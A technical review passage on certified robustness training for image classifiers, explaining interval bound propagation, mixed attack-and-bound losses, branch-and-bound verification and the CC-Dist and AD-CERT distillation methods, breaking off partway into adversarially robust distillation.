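# Knowledge distillation from uncertified teachers into certifiably robust networks

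## Certified training, its cost in accuracy, and knowledge distillation

Certified training methods train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that an algorithm can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's prediction. Networks trained this way classify ordinary images less accurately than networks of the same design trained without this goal. Knowledge distillation is an older, separate technique in which one network, the student, learns partly by imitating another, the teacher, which is trained beforehand and kept fixed.

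Two 2026 studies use distillation to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities. Both methods use a teacher that is very hard to verify.

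### Perturbations and accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In the usual setting, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may raise or lower each one by at most ε, the perturbation radius. A radius of 2/255 allows two steps in either direction on the 256-level scale that image files use. The images an attacker can reach from an image x form a box centred on x, with one dimension for each pixel value, or 3,072 dimensions for a 32×32 colour image.

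The classifier f assigns an image one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. It is robust at x if it predicts the correct class y everywhere in the box. Nobody can test every point, so researchers report several measures. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that re-ran the main certified training methods under equal conditions, defines them much as other papers do. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks, usually the AutoAttack suite. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class under every allowed perturbation.

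The share of images at which the network is robust lies between the certified and empirical figures, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked and a verifier can fail to find a proof that exists. If an image survives the attacks but lacks a proof, it is unknown whether the network is robust there.

### The worst-case loss and its two bounds

Ordinary training lowers a loss L, typically cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For robustness the natural thing to lower is the largest value that the loss takes anywhere in the box:

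L\*(x, y) = max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ within ε of x

Computing this exactly is as hard as verifying the network, which is NP-hard, so training has to use a lower or upper bound instead.

An attack gives a lower bound on L\*, the maximum loss over the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the box, repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the box. The final point, x_adv, is in the box, so its loss cannot exceed L\*. Training on such points, called adversarial training, produces networks that hold up well against attacks, though stronger or different attacks sometimes break them, and their robustness is hard to prove with a verifier.

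The estimate from above needs the margins, that is, the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class i:

z_i(x) = f(x)_y − f(x)_i

The network is right when every margin is positive. A relaxation replaces the set of outputs that the network can really produce over the box with a larger and simpler set that contains it. From the simpler set a verifier can read off a lower bound, z_low, on each margin. Cross-entropy depends on the scores only through the margins, as ln(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), and it rises when any margin falls. Putting the lower bounds in place of the margins therefore gives a loss at least as large as the worst case. With L_adv for the loss at the attacked point and L_ver for the loss computed from the bounds,

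L_adv ≤ L\* ≤ L_ver

The bounds used to compute L_ver can also certify robustness. If every z_low is positive, the network is provably robust at x. Earlier certified training methods minimised L_ver directly, so they trained the network to meet the same condition used to verify it.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the relaxation that requires the least computation and matters most here. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, one layer at a time.

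1. Each pixel starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, which has centre x and radius ε.
2. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps the centres c to Wc + b, and the radii r to |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed.
3. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, acts on the two ends of each interval separately.
4. The last linear layer, with the subtraction of scores folded into it, gives the lower bounds on the margins.

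IBP's bounds are sometimes exact. Mao and colleagues give the toy network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU output and the final output both lie in [0, 2], which is the true range. The bounds can be loose when two values inside the network depend on the same input. For x in [−1, 1], let a = x + 1 and b = x + 1. Both lie in [0, 2], and a − b is always 0. IBP keeps only the two intervals and not the fact that a and b are equal, so it has to allow for a = 0 with b = 2 and the reverse, and it returns [−2, 2] for a − b.

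Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove the general version for networks made only of linear layers. With two layers, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε, which loses every cancellation between positive and negative terms. In the example, W₁ holds the weights 1 and 1, and W₂ holds 1 and −1, so the exact radius is |1 − 1|ε = 0, while IBP gives (1 + 1)ε = 2ε.

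The losses are large enough to make proofs fail. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tiny two-class network with inputs in [−1, 1]². The wrong class's score minus the right one's never rises above −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP can only show that the difference stays below 0.6, which is too weak to prove this. They also measured individual layers and found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the interval radius by between 10 and 100.

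Training against IBP bounds pushes the weights towards values that make the bounds tight, and this seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that, for a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all the paths through the hidden units between each input and output have the same sign. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix could be chosen freely, and those would determine the rest. The proofs cover only linear networks, but in experiments on ReLU networks, IBP training made the bounds nearly exact, while methods that do not use IBP barely tightened them. The same experiments suggest that robustness does not require bounds this tight, so it may be possible to achieve it with less loss of accuracy.

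### Why the loosest bounds train best

Relaxations tighter than IBP have existed for years. CROWN, for instance, bounds each neuron between two linear functions of the previous layer and substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the input. In the example above, it would subtract x + 1 from x + 1 and get 0. One would expect training with such bounds to beat training with IBP.

Training with a tighter relaxation does not always give higher certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one relaxation after another. At a radius of 0.3, certified accuracy was 86.8% with IBP, 83.7% with a slightly tighter interval method called hBox, 75.4% with a hybrid of CROWN and IBP, and 70.2% with CROWN. When they compared the same relaxations on a network with ordinary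 training, CROWN was by far the tightest and IBP the loosest.

Jovanović and colleagues also prove that with a perfect optimiser a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, so the fault must lie in the optimisation. They point to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's loss is not continuous. When a ReLU's input might be negative or positive, CROWN picks one of two lower bounds depending on which end of the input interval is farther from zero. A tiny change in the weights can switch the choice and make the loss jump, and the gradient before the jump gives no information about the loss after it. Sensitivity is how strongly non-linear the loss becomes when the weights change a little. IBP does well on both properties, while each of the tighter relaxations does badly on at least one. Attempts to repair one property often damaged another, so in practice researchers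 have kept IBP for training and looked for ways to soften it.

### Losses that mix an attack with interval bounds

The obvious softening is to train on something between L_adv and L_ver. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, do it in the plainest possible ways, with a single bound weight α between 0 and 1. Their CC-IBP mixes the margins and then takes the loss:

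CC-IBP: L(−[(1 − α) z(x_adv) + α z_low], y)

MTL-IBP takes the two losses first and mixes those:

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver

Suppose there are two classes, the margin at the attacked point is 1, the IBP lower bound is −3, and α is 0.5. CC-IBP averages the margins to −1 and gets a loss of ln(1 + e), about 1.31. MTL-IBP averages the losses 0.31 and 3.05 and gets about 1.68. Because cross-entropy is convex, the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses, so MTL-IBP puts more weight on the bounds for the same α.

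SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, mixes in the input space. It runs an attack, draws a small box of radius αε around the point found (shifting the centre inwards if the small box would stick out of the big one), and computes IBP bounds over the small box only:

SABR: L(−z_low over the small box, y)

At α = 0 the box shrinks to the attacked point, and at α = 1 it fills the whole region. IBP accumulates less error when the box is smaller. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the input radius when the layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they found in trained networks. The loss computed on a smaller box is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, since the worst perturbation may lie outside it.

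IBP-R works differently. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, keep the adversarial loss, with attacks that range over a larger region than the one to be certified, and add a penalty on loose ReLUs:

IBP-R: L_adv + λ Σ u·|l|, over every ReLU whose input interval [l, u] contains zero

A ReLU whose input interval [l, u] lies on one side of zero is linear on that interval and needs no relaxation. If the interval straddles zero, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle of area ½u·|l|, so the penalty shrinks the region where a verifier's bounds can be loose.

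De Palma and colleagues call the property shared by CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR expressivity. A family of losses is expressive if it equals L_adv at α = 0 and L_ver at α = 1, stays between them for every α, and rises continuously as α grows. IBP-R is not expressive, because no value of λ turns it into the IBP loss. In their 2023 paper, they argue that this range matters more than the particular formula, and the evidence is fairly good. With careful tuning, all the expressive losses they tried gave similar results on the larger datasets. The best α varies a great deal with the radius. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, CC-IBP did best with α near 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and near 0.5 at 8/255.

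They also tested the common belief that a training loss should approximate the worst case as closely as possible. Using a strong verifier's estimate of L\*, they found that the best models at 2/255 came from losses above the estimate, and the best at 8/255 from losses below it. So α has to be tuned, with little guidance from theory.

When Mao and colleagues tuned all methods equally for CTBENCH, the mixed method MTL-IBP outperformed plain IBP on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, it raised standard accuracy from 67.49% to 78.82% and certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 48.51% to 54.28%, but certified accuracy barely changed (35.28% against 35.41%). They also report that the advantage of recent methods shrinks once older ones are properly tuned, which is a reason to distrust small improvements over a baseline copied from an earlier paper.

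### Branch-and-bound

A mixed loss with a small α leaves the network's IBP bounds loose, so IBP can certify far fewer images than the network is robust on. Proving robustness therefore requires a stronger verifier after training, and branch-and-bound is the standard choice.

The verifier first computes bounds with a relaxation, usually one of the tight linear ones that work poorly for training. If all the margins are positive, it has proved the image robust. If an attack finds a perturbation that fools the network, the image is not robust. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two cases. In the first, the input is at most zero and the output is zero, and in the second, the input is at least zero and passes through unchanged. Neither case has relaxation error at that neuron. The verifier bounds both cases again and keeps splitting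 until it has settled every case or time runs out.

Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network. Training therefore still matters, because IBP terms in the loss make the network simple enough for the search to finish. When Mao and colleagues ran their verifier on adversarially trained networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none of the first ten images on any of their benchmarks. The sample is small, but researchers in the field would expect this result. Branch-and-bound is not always necessary for good results, since on TinyImageNet and reduced-size ImageNet the networks of De Palma and colleagues beat earlier certified accuracies even with verifiers that need less computation.

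An image on which the verifier times out counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Figures from studies that use different verifiers are therefore only partly comparable. In De Palma's experiments, the time limit is 600 seconds per image, and checking the networks for reduced-size ImageNet took roughly 12 days.

### The shared test bed

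The literature has at least settled on common datasets and a common network. The network is CNN-7, a convolutional network of seven layers with ReLU activations and batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations that steadies training) after every layer but the last. It is small by current standards, which keeps verification feasible. The benchmarks are these:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Image size | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images |
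|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet64 (ImageNet at reduced size) | 1/255 | 64×64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

Certified training on these datasets needs careful initialisation and a gradual increase in the perturbation radius. In De Palma's setup, which follows earlier work, the weights are initialised to keep the IBP intervals small. The first epoch uses ordinary training, and the radius then grows from zero to its target. On CIFAR-10, this growth takes 80 of the 160 to 260 epochs.

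Researchers usually tune their settings directly on the evaluation images, which probably inflates every method's results a little. Because distillation adds settings to tune, it may benefit more than simpler methods. De Palma follows this convention in 2026, as he and his colleagues did in 2023, to keep comparisons with earlier results fair.

### What a teacher could add

On all of these benchmarks, the best certifiable networks are clearly less accurate on ordinary images than adversarially trained ones, by about ten points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by much more at 8/255. They are also less accurate under actual attacks. Both kinds of network use the same CNN-7 architecture, so its limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Certified training fails to find a better classifier that the architecture can represent.

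Distillation is a natural thing to try in that position. Its original form goes back to work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, whose aim was to compress a large network into a small one. The student learns from the correct label and also from the teacher's full set of class probabilities, the soft labels, which carry information that a single label lacks, such as how far a picture of a cat also resembles a dog. In De Palma's notation, with a distillation weight written here as β, the loss is

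L(f(x), y) + β T² KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum over classes of p_teacher · ln(p_teacher / p_student), and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Both networks divide their scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, but 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 4, so a higher temperature gives more weight to the teacher's predictions for the less likely classes. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures. Melis and colleagues write the same objective with weights 1 − α and α on the two terms, where α is unrelated to the bound weight above.

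Feature distillation asks for agreement further inside the network. Write h(x) for the student's activations before its last layer and h_teacher(x) for the teacher's. If the two have the same number of entries, the simplest version penalises the squared distance between them:

L(f(x), y) + β ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Both formulas compare the networks only on the unperturbed image, and neither contains anything that would make a student robust, let alone provably robust. Using them in certified training requires deciding where to include the attack and the IBP bounds.

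The teacher is meant to supply a better representation of the images while the certified loss keeps the student verifiable. However, if tight IBP bounds rule out many sign patterns in the weights, a certifiable student may be unable to reproduce some of what the teacher computes, however heavily the distillation loss is weighted. A gain from distillation also need not mean that the student has learned anything about robustness. De Palma cites earlier findings that, in both ordinary and adversarial training, a student can outperform a teacher with the same architecture and training goal simply because imitation acts as a regulariser.

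## The case for matching the teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks may be more accurate than certifiable ones of the same architecture because they learn better features, meaning activations that make the classes easier for the last layer to separate. CC-Dist, short for CC-IBP Distillation, is based on this explanation. De Palma trains the student with the CC-IBP loss plus a distillation term that pulls its features towards those of an adversarially trained teacher. He expects the student to gain some of the teacher's accuracy on ordinary images and some of its resistance to attacks, while the CC-IBP loss keeps the student verifiable.

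Feature matching requires only the teacher's feature vector for each unperturbed training image. Nobody has to compute bounds for the teacher, so it does not matter that a verifier can prove very little about it. After training, the verifier checks only the student.

Features also carry more detail than class scores. On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 has 512 features but only 10 scores. A student that matches the features can still learn a last layer quite different from the teacher's. De Palma suspects that this flexibility helps, because a version of his method that matched the outputs performed worse.

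Certified training had already proved useful to adversarial training. In *On Using Certified Training Towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma et al. (2025) tuned a certified training method to improve robustness against attacks. The tuned method prevented catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. CC-Dist works in the opposite direction, using what an adversarially trained network has learned to help certified training.

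### A worst-case distance between features

Standard feature distillation puts no limit on how far the student's features move once an attacker changes the pixels. De Palma starts from the largest distance that any allowed perturbation can cause:

R\*(x) = max ‖h(x′) − h_teacher(x)‖², over all x′ within ε of x

The teacher's features always come from the unperturbed image x, and only the student's input varies. R\* is small when the student's features are close to the teacher's clean features for every input in the box.

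A small R\* would also make the student robust. Each margin is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If v holds the weights for one margin, then by Cauchy–Schwarz that margin always stays within ‖v‖√R\* of the value the student's last layer would give on the teacher's clean features. If the last layer separates the classes on the teacher's features by more than this amount, no perturbation in the box can change the prediction. So a single feature loss could in principle improve both accuracy and robustness.

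Finding R\* exactly is a non-convex optimisation problem, so De Palma bounds it from below with an attack and from above with IBP, as with L\*.

The lower bound is the distance at the attacked image:

R_adv = ‖h(x_adv) − h_teacher(x)‖² ≤ R\*

CC-IBP already computes x_adv for its own loss, so this term needs no second attack. But the attack is designed to increase the classification loss, not the feature distance, so R_adv may be well below R\*.

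For the upper bound, IBP stops one layer early and gives an interval from h_low to h_up for each feature. Write t for the teacher's clean features and i for the position of a feature. De Palma's Proposition 3.1 states that

R_ver = Σ max{(h_low,i − t_i)², (h_up,i − t_i)²} ≥ R\*

The proof has three steps.

1. The squared distance is a sum over features. Its maximum cannot exceed the sum of the separate maxima, because separate maxima let every feature have its own worst perturbation.
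2. The values that a feature can really take lie inside its IBP interval, so maximising over the whole interval can only give a larger or equal result.
3. The squared distance from a fixed number is largest at one end of an interval, so checking the two ends is enough.

The first two steps both introduce slack. Suppose a student has two features with values s and 1 − s, where s runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves through the box, and the teacher's features are both 0. The true worst case is 1, because the student's features cannot both be 1. R_ver adds 1 for each feature and gives 2, even though both intervals are exact. In a real network, IBP's intervals are also too wide, so the gap can be much larger.

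For an interval with centre c and half-width r, the larger of the two squared distances in R_ver is (|c − t| + r)². Lowering it moves the centre of the student's interval towards the teacher's feature t and also narrows the interval. IBP needs narrow feature intervals to give good bounds on the margins, so at this end of the range the distillation term also helps verifiability directly.

### Mixing the two bounds

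Like CC-IBP, the feature loss has a bound weight α that sets its position between the two bounds. De Palma moves both ends of each interval towards the student's features at the attacked image:

h_low(α) = (1 − α) h(x_adv) + α h_low

h_up(α) = (1 − α) h(x_adv) + α h_up

R(α) = Σ max{(h_low(α)_i − t_i)², (h_up(α)_i − t_i)²}

Proposition 3.2 shows that R(α) has the three properties that make a classification loss expressive. It equals R_adv at α = 0 and R_ver at α = 1, it stays between them for α between 0 and 1, and it is continuous and never decreases as α grows. The proof relies on each interval containing all the intervals for smaller α, so that the maximum over the interval cannot fall as α grows. The intervals are nested in this way because each one is a single point at α = 0, the feature's value at the attacked image, and that value lies between the IBP bounds. Raising α can therefore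 only move the lower end down and the upper end up.

For example, a single feature might have a teacher value of 0.8, a student value of 0.5 at the attacked image, and an IBP interval of [0.1, 1.4].

| α | Mixed interval | Distance to the far end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | [0.496, 0.509] | 0.304 | about 0.092 |
| 0.5 | [0.3, 0.95] | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | [0.1, 1.4] | 0.7 | 0.49 |

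De Palma uses the two middle values of α on CIFAR-10, 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. At α = 0.01, the loss is almost the plain distance at the attacked image and barely penalizes the width of the interval. If the half-width of the IBP interval grows slightly around the same centre, the loss rises at a rate of about 0.006 per unit of half-width at α = 0.01, compared with 0.5 at α = 0.5 and 1.4 at α = 1. Distillation at the small radius therefore mostly trains the student to imitate the teacher, while at the large radius it also penalizes loose bounds fairly strongly.

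The inequalities hold only if the attacked image, x_adv, lies in the box. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma follows earlier work in training with an attack region 2.1 times as wide as the certified one, so x_adv can fall outside the box and the ordering can fail. This is probably harmless, since a good classification loss doesn't need to approximate the worst case closely either.

### The link between the distillation term and CC-IBP

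CC-Dist adds the feature loss to CC-IBP with a distillation weight β and uses the same α in both terms:

CC-Dist: L(−[(1 − α) z(x_adv) + α z_low], y) + β R(α)

Two separate settings would have been possible. The argument for a single one is Lemma 3.3, which holds whenever the student's last layer is affine, that is, linear plus a constant. Let W and b be the weights and constants that turn features into margins. Split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The lemma states that the mixed margins inside CC-IBP satisfy

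(1 − α) z(x_adv) + α z_low = W⁺ h_low(α) + W⁻ h_up(α) + b

To get the lowest possible margin, IBP uses a feature's lower bound where its weight is positive and its upper bound where its weight is negative, so z_low = W⁺ h_low + W⁻ h_up + b. At the attacked image each feature has a single value, so z(x_adv) = W⁺ h(x_adv) + W⁻ h(x_adv) + b. Averaging the two with weights α and 1 − α and grouping the W⁺ and W⁻ terms gives the formula.

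As a check, we can add a second feature to the one in the table, with the value 0.4 at the attacked image and the IBP interval [0.2, 1.0]. If the margin is twice the first feature minus the second, it equals 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 at the attacked image, and its IBP lower bound is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. CC-IBP with α = 0.5 averages these to get −0.1. Mixing the features first gives the same result, because the lower end for the first feature is 0.3, the upper end for the second is 0.7, and 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1.

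CC-IBP's classification loss thus depends on the student only through the ends of the mixed intervals and the last layer. The distillation term pulls those same interval ends towards the teacher's features only if it uses the same α. For example, with α = 0.5 in the classification loss and α = 0 in the distillation term, the student could match the teacher perfectly at the attacked image without the teacher guiding the wide intervals that determine the classification loss. Sharing α also leaves one fewer setting to tune.

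But the lemma is an identity, so it cannot show that sharing α trains better networks. De Palma tested this on CIFAR-10 by keeping the CC-IBP loss fixed and changing the distillation term, retuning β and the teacher somewhat for each version. At 2/255, the full method reached 81.55% standard and 64.60% certified accuracy. Matching only the attacked features (α = 0 in the distillation term) gave 81.74% and 64.22%, and matching the student's features on the unperturbed image gave 81.52% and 64.50%. Using the full IBP intervals (α = 1) gave 79.84% and 63.93%, and required a distillation weight ten thousand times smaller. CC-IBP without a teacher reached 79.51% and 63.50%.

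At 8/255 the versions performed similarly, with standard accuracies from 54.65% to 55.91% and certified accuracies from 35.06% to 35.55%. The versions with the highest standard accuracy tended to have slightly lower certified accuracy. These are single runs, and De Palma warns that repeating them could change the ranking. Sharing α looks like a safe default that avoids a bad choice at 2/255. But ordinary matching on unperturbed images does almost as well at that radius, so most of the benefit there seems to come from the teacher's features and little from accounting for the worst case.

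### How the training runs

The teacher, another CNN-7 initialised in the same way as the student, is trained first, using only images attacked with 10 steps of PGD, each a quarter of the radius long. Its training is short, lasting 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet64 and 100 on TinyImageNet. The learning rate rises from 0 to 0.2 during the first half and returns to 0 during the second. An ℓ1 penalty on the absolute size of its weights regularises the teacher.

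De Palma then keeps the teacher fixed and trains the student on batches of 128 images. After the initial epoch of ordinary training, each update goes as follows.

1. An attack on the student produces x_adv. On most benchmarks it takes a single large step from a random starting point, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it takes eight smaller ones over the enlarged region.
2. IBP passes the box around x through the student and returns the feature intervals and the margin bounds z_low.
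3. The teacher computes its features on the unperturbed image.
4. The two terms of the loss mix the attacked values with the IBP bounds, using the same α.
5. The optimiser changes the student's weights to lower the sum.

An extra penalty helps control the IBP bounds while the perturbation radius grows to its target. This ramp-up takes 80 of the 160 epochs on TinyImageNet and 20 of the 80 on ImageNet64. The student's learning rate starts at 0.0005 and drops by a factor of five twice near the end of training.

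The distillation weight is β = 5/w, where w is the number of features. Dividing by w makes the distillation term five times the average squared discrepancy per feature, whatever the network's width. CNN-7 has 512 features on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For ImageNet64, which has 1,000 classes, De Palma widened the last hidden layer to 1,024 to keep more features than class scores. He chose 5/w in early experiments on CIFAR-10 and then kept it throughout, although other values shift the balance between the two accuracies.

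CC-Dist still received some tuning that CC-IBP could not, which slightly favours it in any comparison. De Palma trained several candidate teachers with different ℓ1 penalties and numbers of epochs, and chose among them by how well the resulting student performed on the evaluation images. For CIFAR-10, however, he took the student's α and ℓ1 penalty from earlier work on CC-IBP without adjusting them for distillation. The baseline runs on the same code with β set to zero, so implementation details should not account for the difference.

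### Accuracy with and without the teacher

In the first repetition of the main experiment, CC-Dist had higher standard and certified accuracy than CC-IBP on all four benchmarks (figures in per cent):

| Benchmark | Standard, CC-IBP | Standard, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.51 | 81.55 | 63.50 | 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.46 | 55.13 | 35.42 | 35.52 |
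| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.28 | 43.78 | 26.53 | 27.88 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.94 | 28.17 | 13.69 | 13.96 |

De Palma ran the experiment six times, whereas most papers in the field report one run because verification is so slow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, average standard accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% (1.76 points) and average certified accuracy rose from 63.51% to 64.43% (0.92 points). The average gains in standard and certified accuracy were 2.55 and 1.16 points on TinyImageNet, and 2.21 and 0.56 points on ImageNet64.

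The gains in standard accuracy at the small radii are about the same in the first run as on average, so they do not depend on one lucky run. The certified gains are smaller and vary more. On ImageNet64, the certified gain in the first run is 0.27 points, less than half the average. Given this variation, the certified gain of 0.10 points in the table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or ten images out of 10,000, is no evidence that distillation improves certified accuracy at the larger radius. The gain in standard accuracy there is also modest, at 0.67 points.

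On TinyImageNet, the table's results use α = 0.005 for CC-Dist and α = 0.003 for CC-IBP. The teacher also helps when both methods use α = 0.003, with CC-Dist reaching 44.08% standard and 27.40% certified accuracy, both higher than CC-IBP's.

Comparisons with earlier published results overstate the benefit of distillation, which is better measured by comparing CC-Dist with a retuned CC-IBP. On ImageNet64, the best mixed loss in the 2023 paper by De Palma and colleagues had 22.73% standard accuracy, 5.44 points below CC-Dist. But De Palma found that CC-IBP itself improves with a smaller α than the 2023 paper used. This accounts for 3.21 of those points, leaving 2.23 for distillation. On TinyImageNet, the new α and the teacher each account for about half of the total improvement of about five points.

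Compared with earlier results, distillation seems to help mainly by raising standard accuracy at a given level of certified accuracy, as one would expect if the student inherits better features. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues had already practically matched CC-Dist's average certified accuracy, but its standard accuracy was nearly three points lower. The gap is larger on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP had reached 27.73% certified accuracy and 35.97% standard accuracy. The CC-Dist network in the table matches that certified accuracy and improves standard accuracy by almost eight points, though part of this gain again comes from the smaller α.

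The gains are large by the standards of the field. De Palma compares them with the gains earlier methods made over their predecessors. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved standard accuracy by 1.05 points and certified accuracy by 0.87, and CC-IBP then added 0.20 and 0.50. On TinyImageNet, though, SABR's gains of 2.93 and 2.59 points were larger than CC-Dist's. He excludes CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because a different kind of network, designed to limit how fast its outputs can change, holds the record there. One such network, SortNet, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy with 54.84% standard accuracy, and CNN-7's certified accuracy remains far below that even with distillation.

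### The cost in computing time

The distillation term lengthens the student's training by only 2% to 4%, but training the teacher adds more time. With the teacher included, CC-Dist takes about 17% longer than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, about 40% longer on ImageNet64 and about 70% longer on TinyImageNet, where the teacher needs its longer schedule. A laboratory would avoid most of this extra time if it already had a suitable teacher and didn't have to train several candidates to find a good one.

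Verification also takes longer. From measurements on the first 500 images of each benchmark, De Palma estimates that certifying a CC-Dist network takes between 55% and 75% longer than certifying the CC-IBP network. He presents this as a trade-off for higher certified accuracy. The slowdown also suggests that distillation leaves more images for branch-and-bound to settle by search, which would make sense if the student's features had moved towards those of a network that is very hard to verify. The CC-IBP term has kept the student certifiable, but probably by a smaller margin.

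### Other networks and a larger teacher

De Palma also tried CC-Dist on two other networks, using CIFAR-10 at 2/255, because results on one small architecture might be peculiar to it. The lemma requires only an affine last layer and IBP bounds on the features, so it isn't limited to ReLUs or a plain stack of layers. One network is CNN-7 with its ReLUs replaced by the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. The other is PreActResNet18, a deeper residual network, in which shortcut connections carry activations past some of the layers. Each teacher has the same architecture as its student.

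| Network | Standard, CC-IBP | Standard, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 with tanh | 71.29 | 72.38 | 47.39 | 49.42 |
| PreActResNet18 | 73.40 | 74.01 | 52.88 | 53.63 |

The branch-and-bound software supports neither network, so the certified figures (again in per cent) come from CROWN alone and are not comparable with those for the ordinary CNN-7. Comparisons within each row are fair, and distillation helps on both measures. The certified gain of two points with tanh is larger than any in the main experiment, and it shows that the benefit can appear without a branch-and-bound search after training. Still, each figure comes from a single run, and the gains on the residual network, 0.61 and 0.75 points, are small enough that a repeat run could change them noticeably.

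If students inherit better features, a better teacher should produce a better student. De Palma ran a first test of this on TinyImageNet by giving a CNN-7 student a PreActResNet18 teacher. This teacher had 50.90% standard accuracy, compared with 47.18% for the usual CNN-7 teacher, and resisted attacks better. Its student was worse, with 43.03% standard and 26.09% certified accuracy, against 44.08% and 27.40% for the CNN-7 teacher's student. Its student's certified accuracy was also slightly below that of CC-IBP without a teacher.

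The comparison is uneven because the larger teacher trained for 30 epochs and the smaller one for 100, and De Palma hopes that longer training would help. But the larger teacher was the more accurate classifier even with less training, and its student still did worse, so a teacher's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value for distillation. A likely reason is that the student is a small network that has to reproduce the teacher's features one by one and is also trained to keep its bounds tight. Features from a network of the same design may be easier to copy under those conditions.

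## The case for matching the teacher's soft labels on attacked inputs

A teacher's class probabilities constrain a student less than the teacher's features do. The student has to match only one number per class, and it can do so with any features, including ones that keep its bounds tight. AD-CERT (Adversarial Distillation for Certification) uses soft labels to leave the student this freedom. Its distillation term comes from earlier work on resistance to attacks, which did not try to certify the student.

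### Earlier work on distilling robustness

Ordinary distillation does not reliably pass on a teacher's robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled several teachers on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images and attacked the students with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher classified 44.46% of attacked images correctly, and its student, a small MobileNetV2, classified 38.21% correctly. A larger teacher was slightly more robust, at 45.75%, but its student classified only 5.46% correctly.

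The remedy that Goldblum and colleagues propose, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), compares the teacher's answer on the clean image with the student's answer on the attacked one:

ARD: (1 − λ) L(f(x), y) + λ T² KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv))

PGD finds x_adv by raising the student's ordinary classification loss. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues mostly set λ to 1, so the correct label affects training only through the attack. The MobileNetV2 student of the same ResNet18 then reached 50.22% accuracy under attack, which was higher than its teacher's accuracy and the 46.90% reached by a MobileNetV2 with ordinary adversarial training.

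They also tried adding a KL term on the clean image, which raised standard accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robustness. Giving the attacked image to the teacher as well as the student lowered both standard and robust accuracy.

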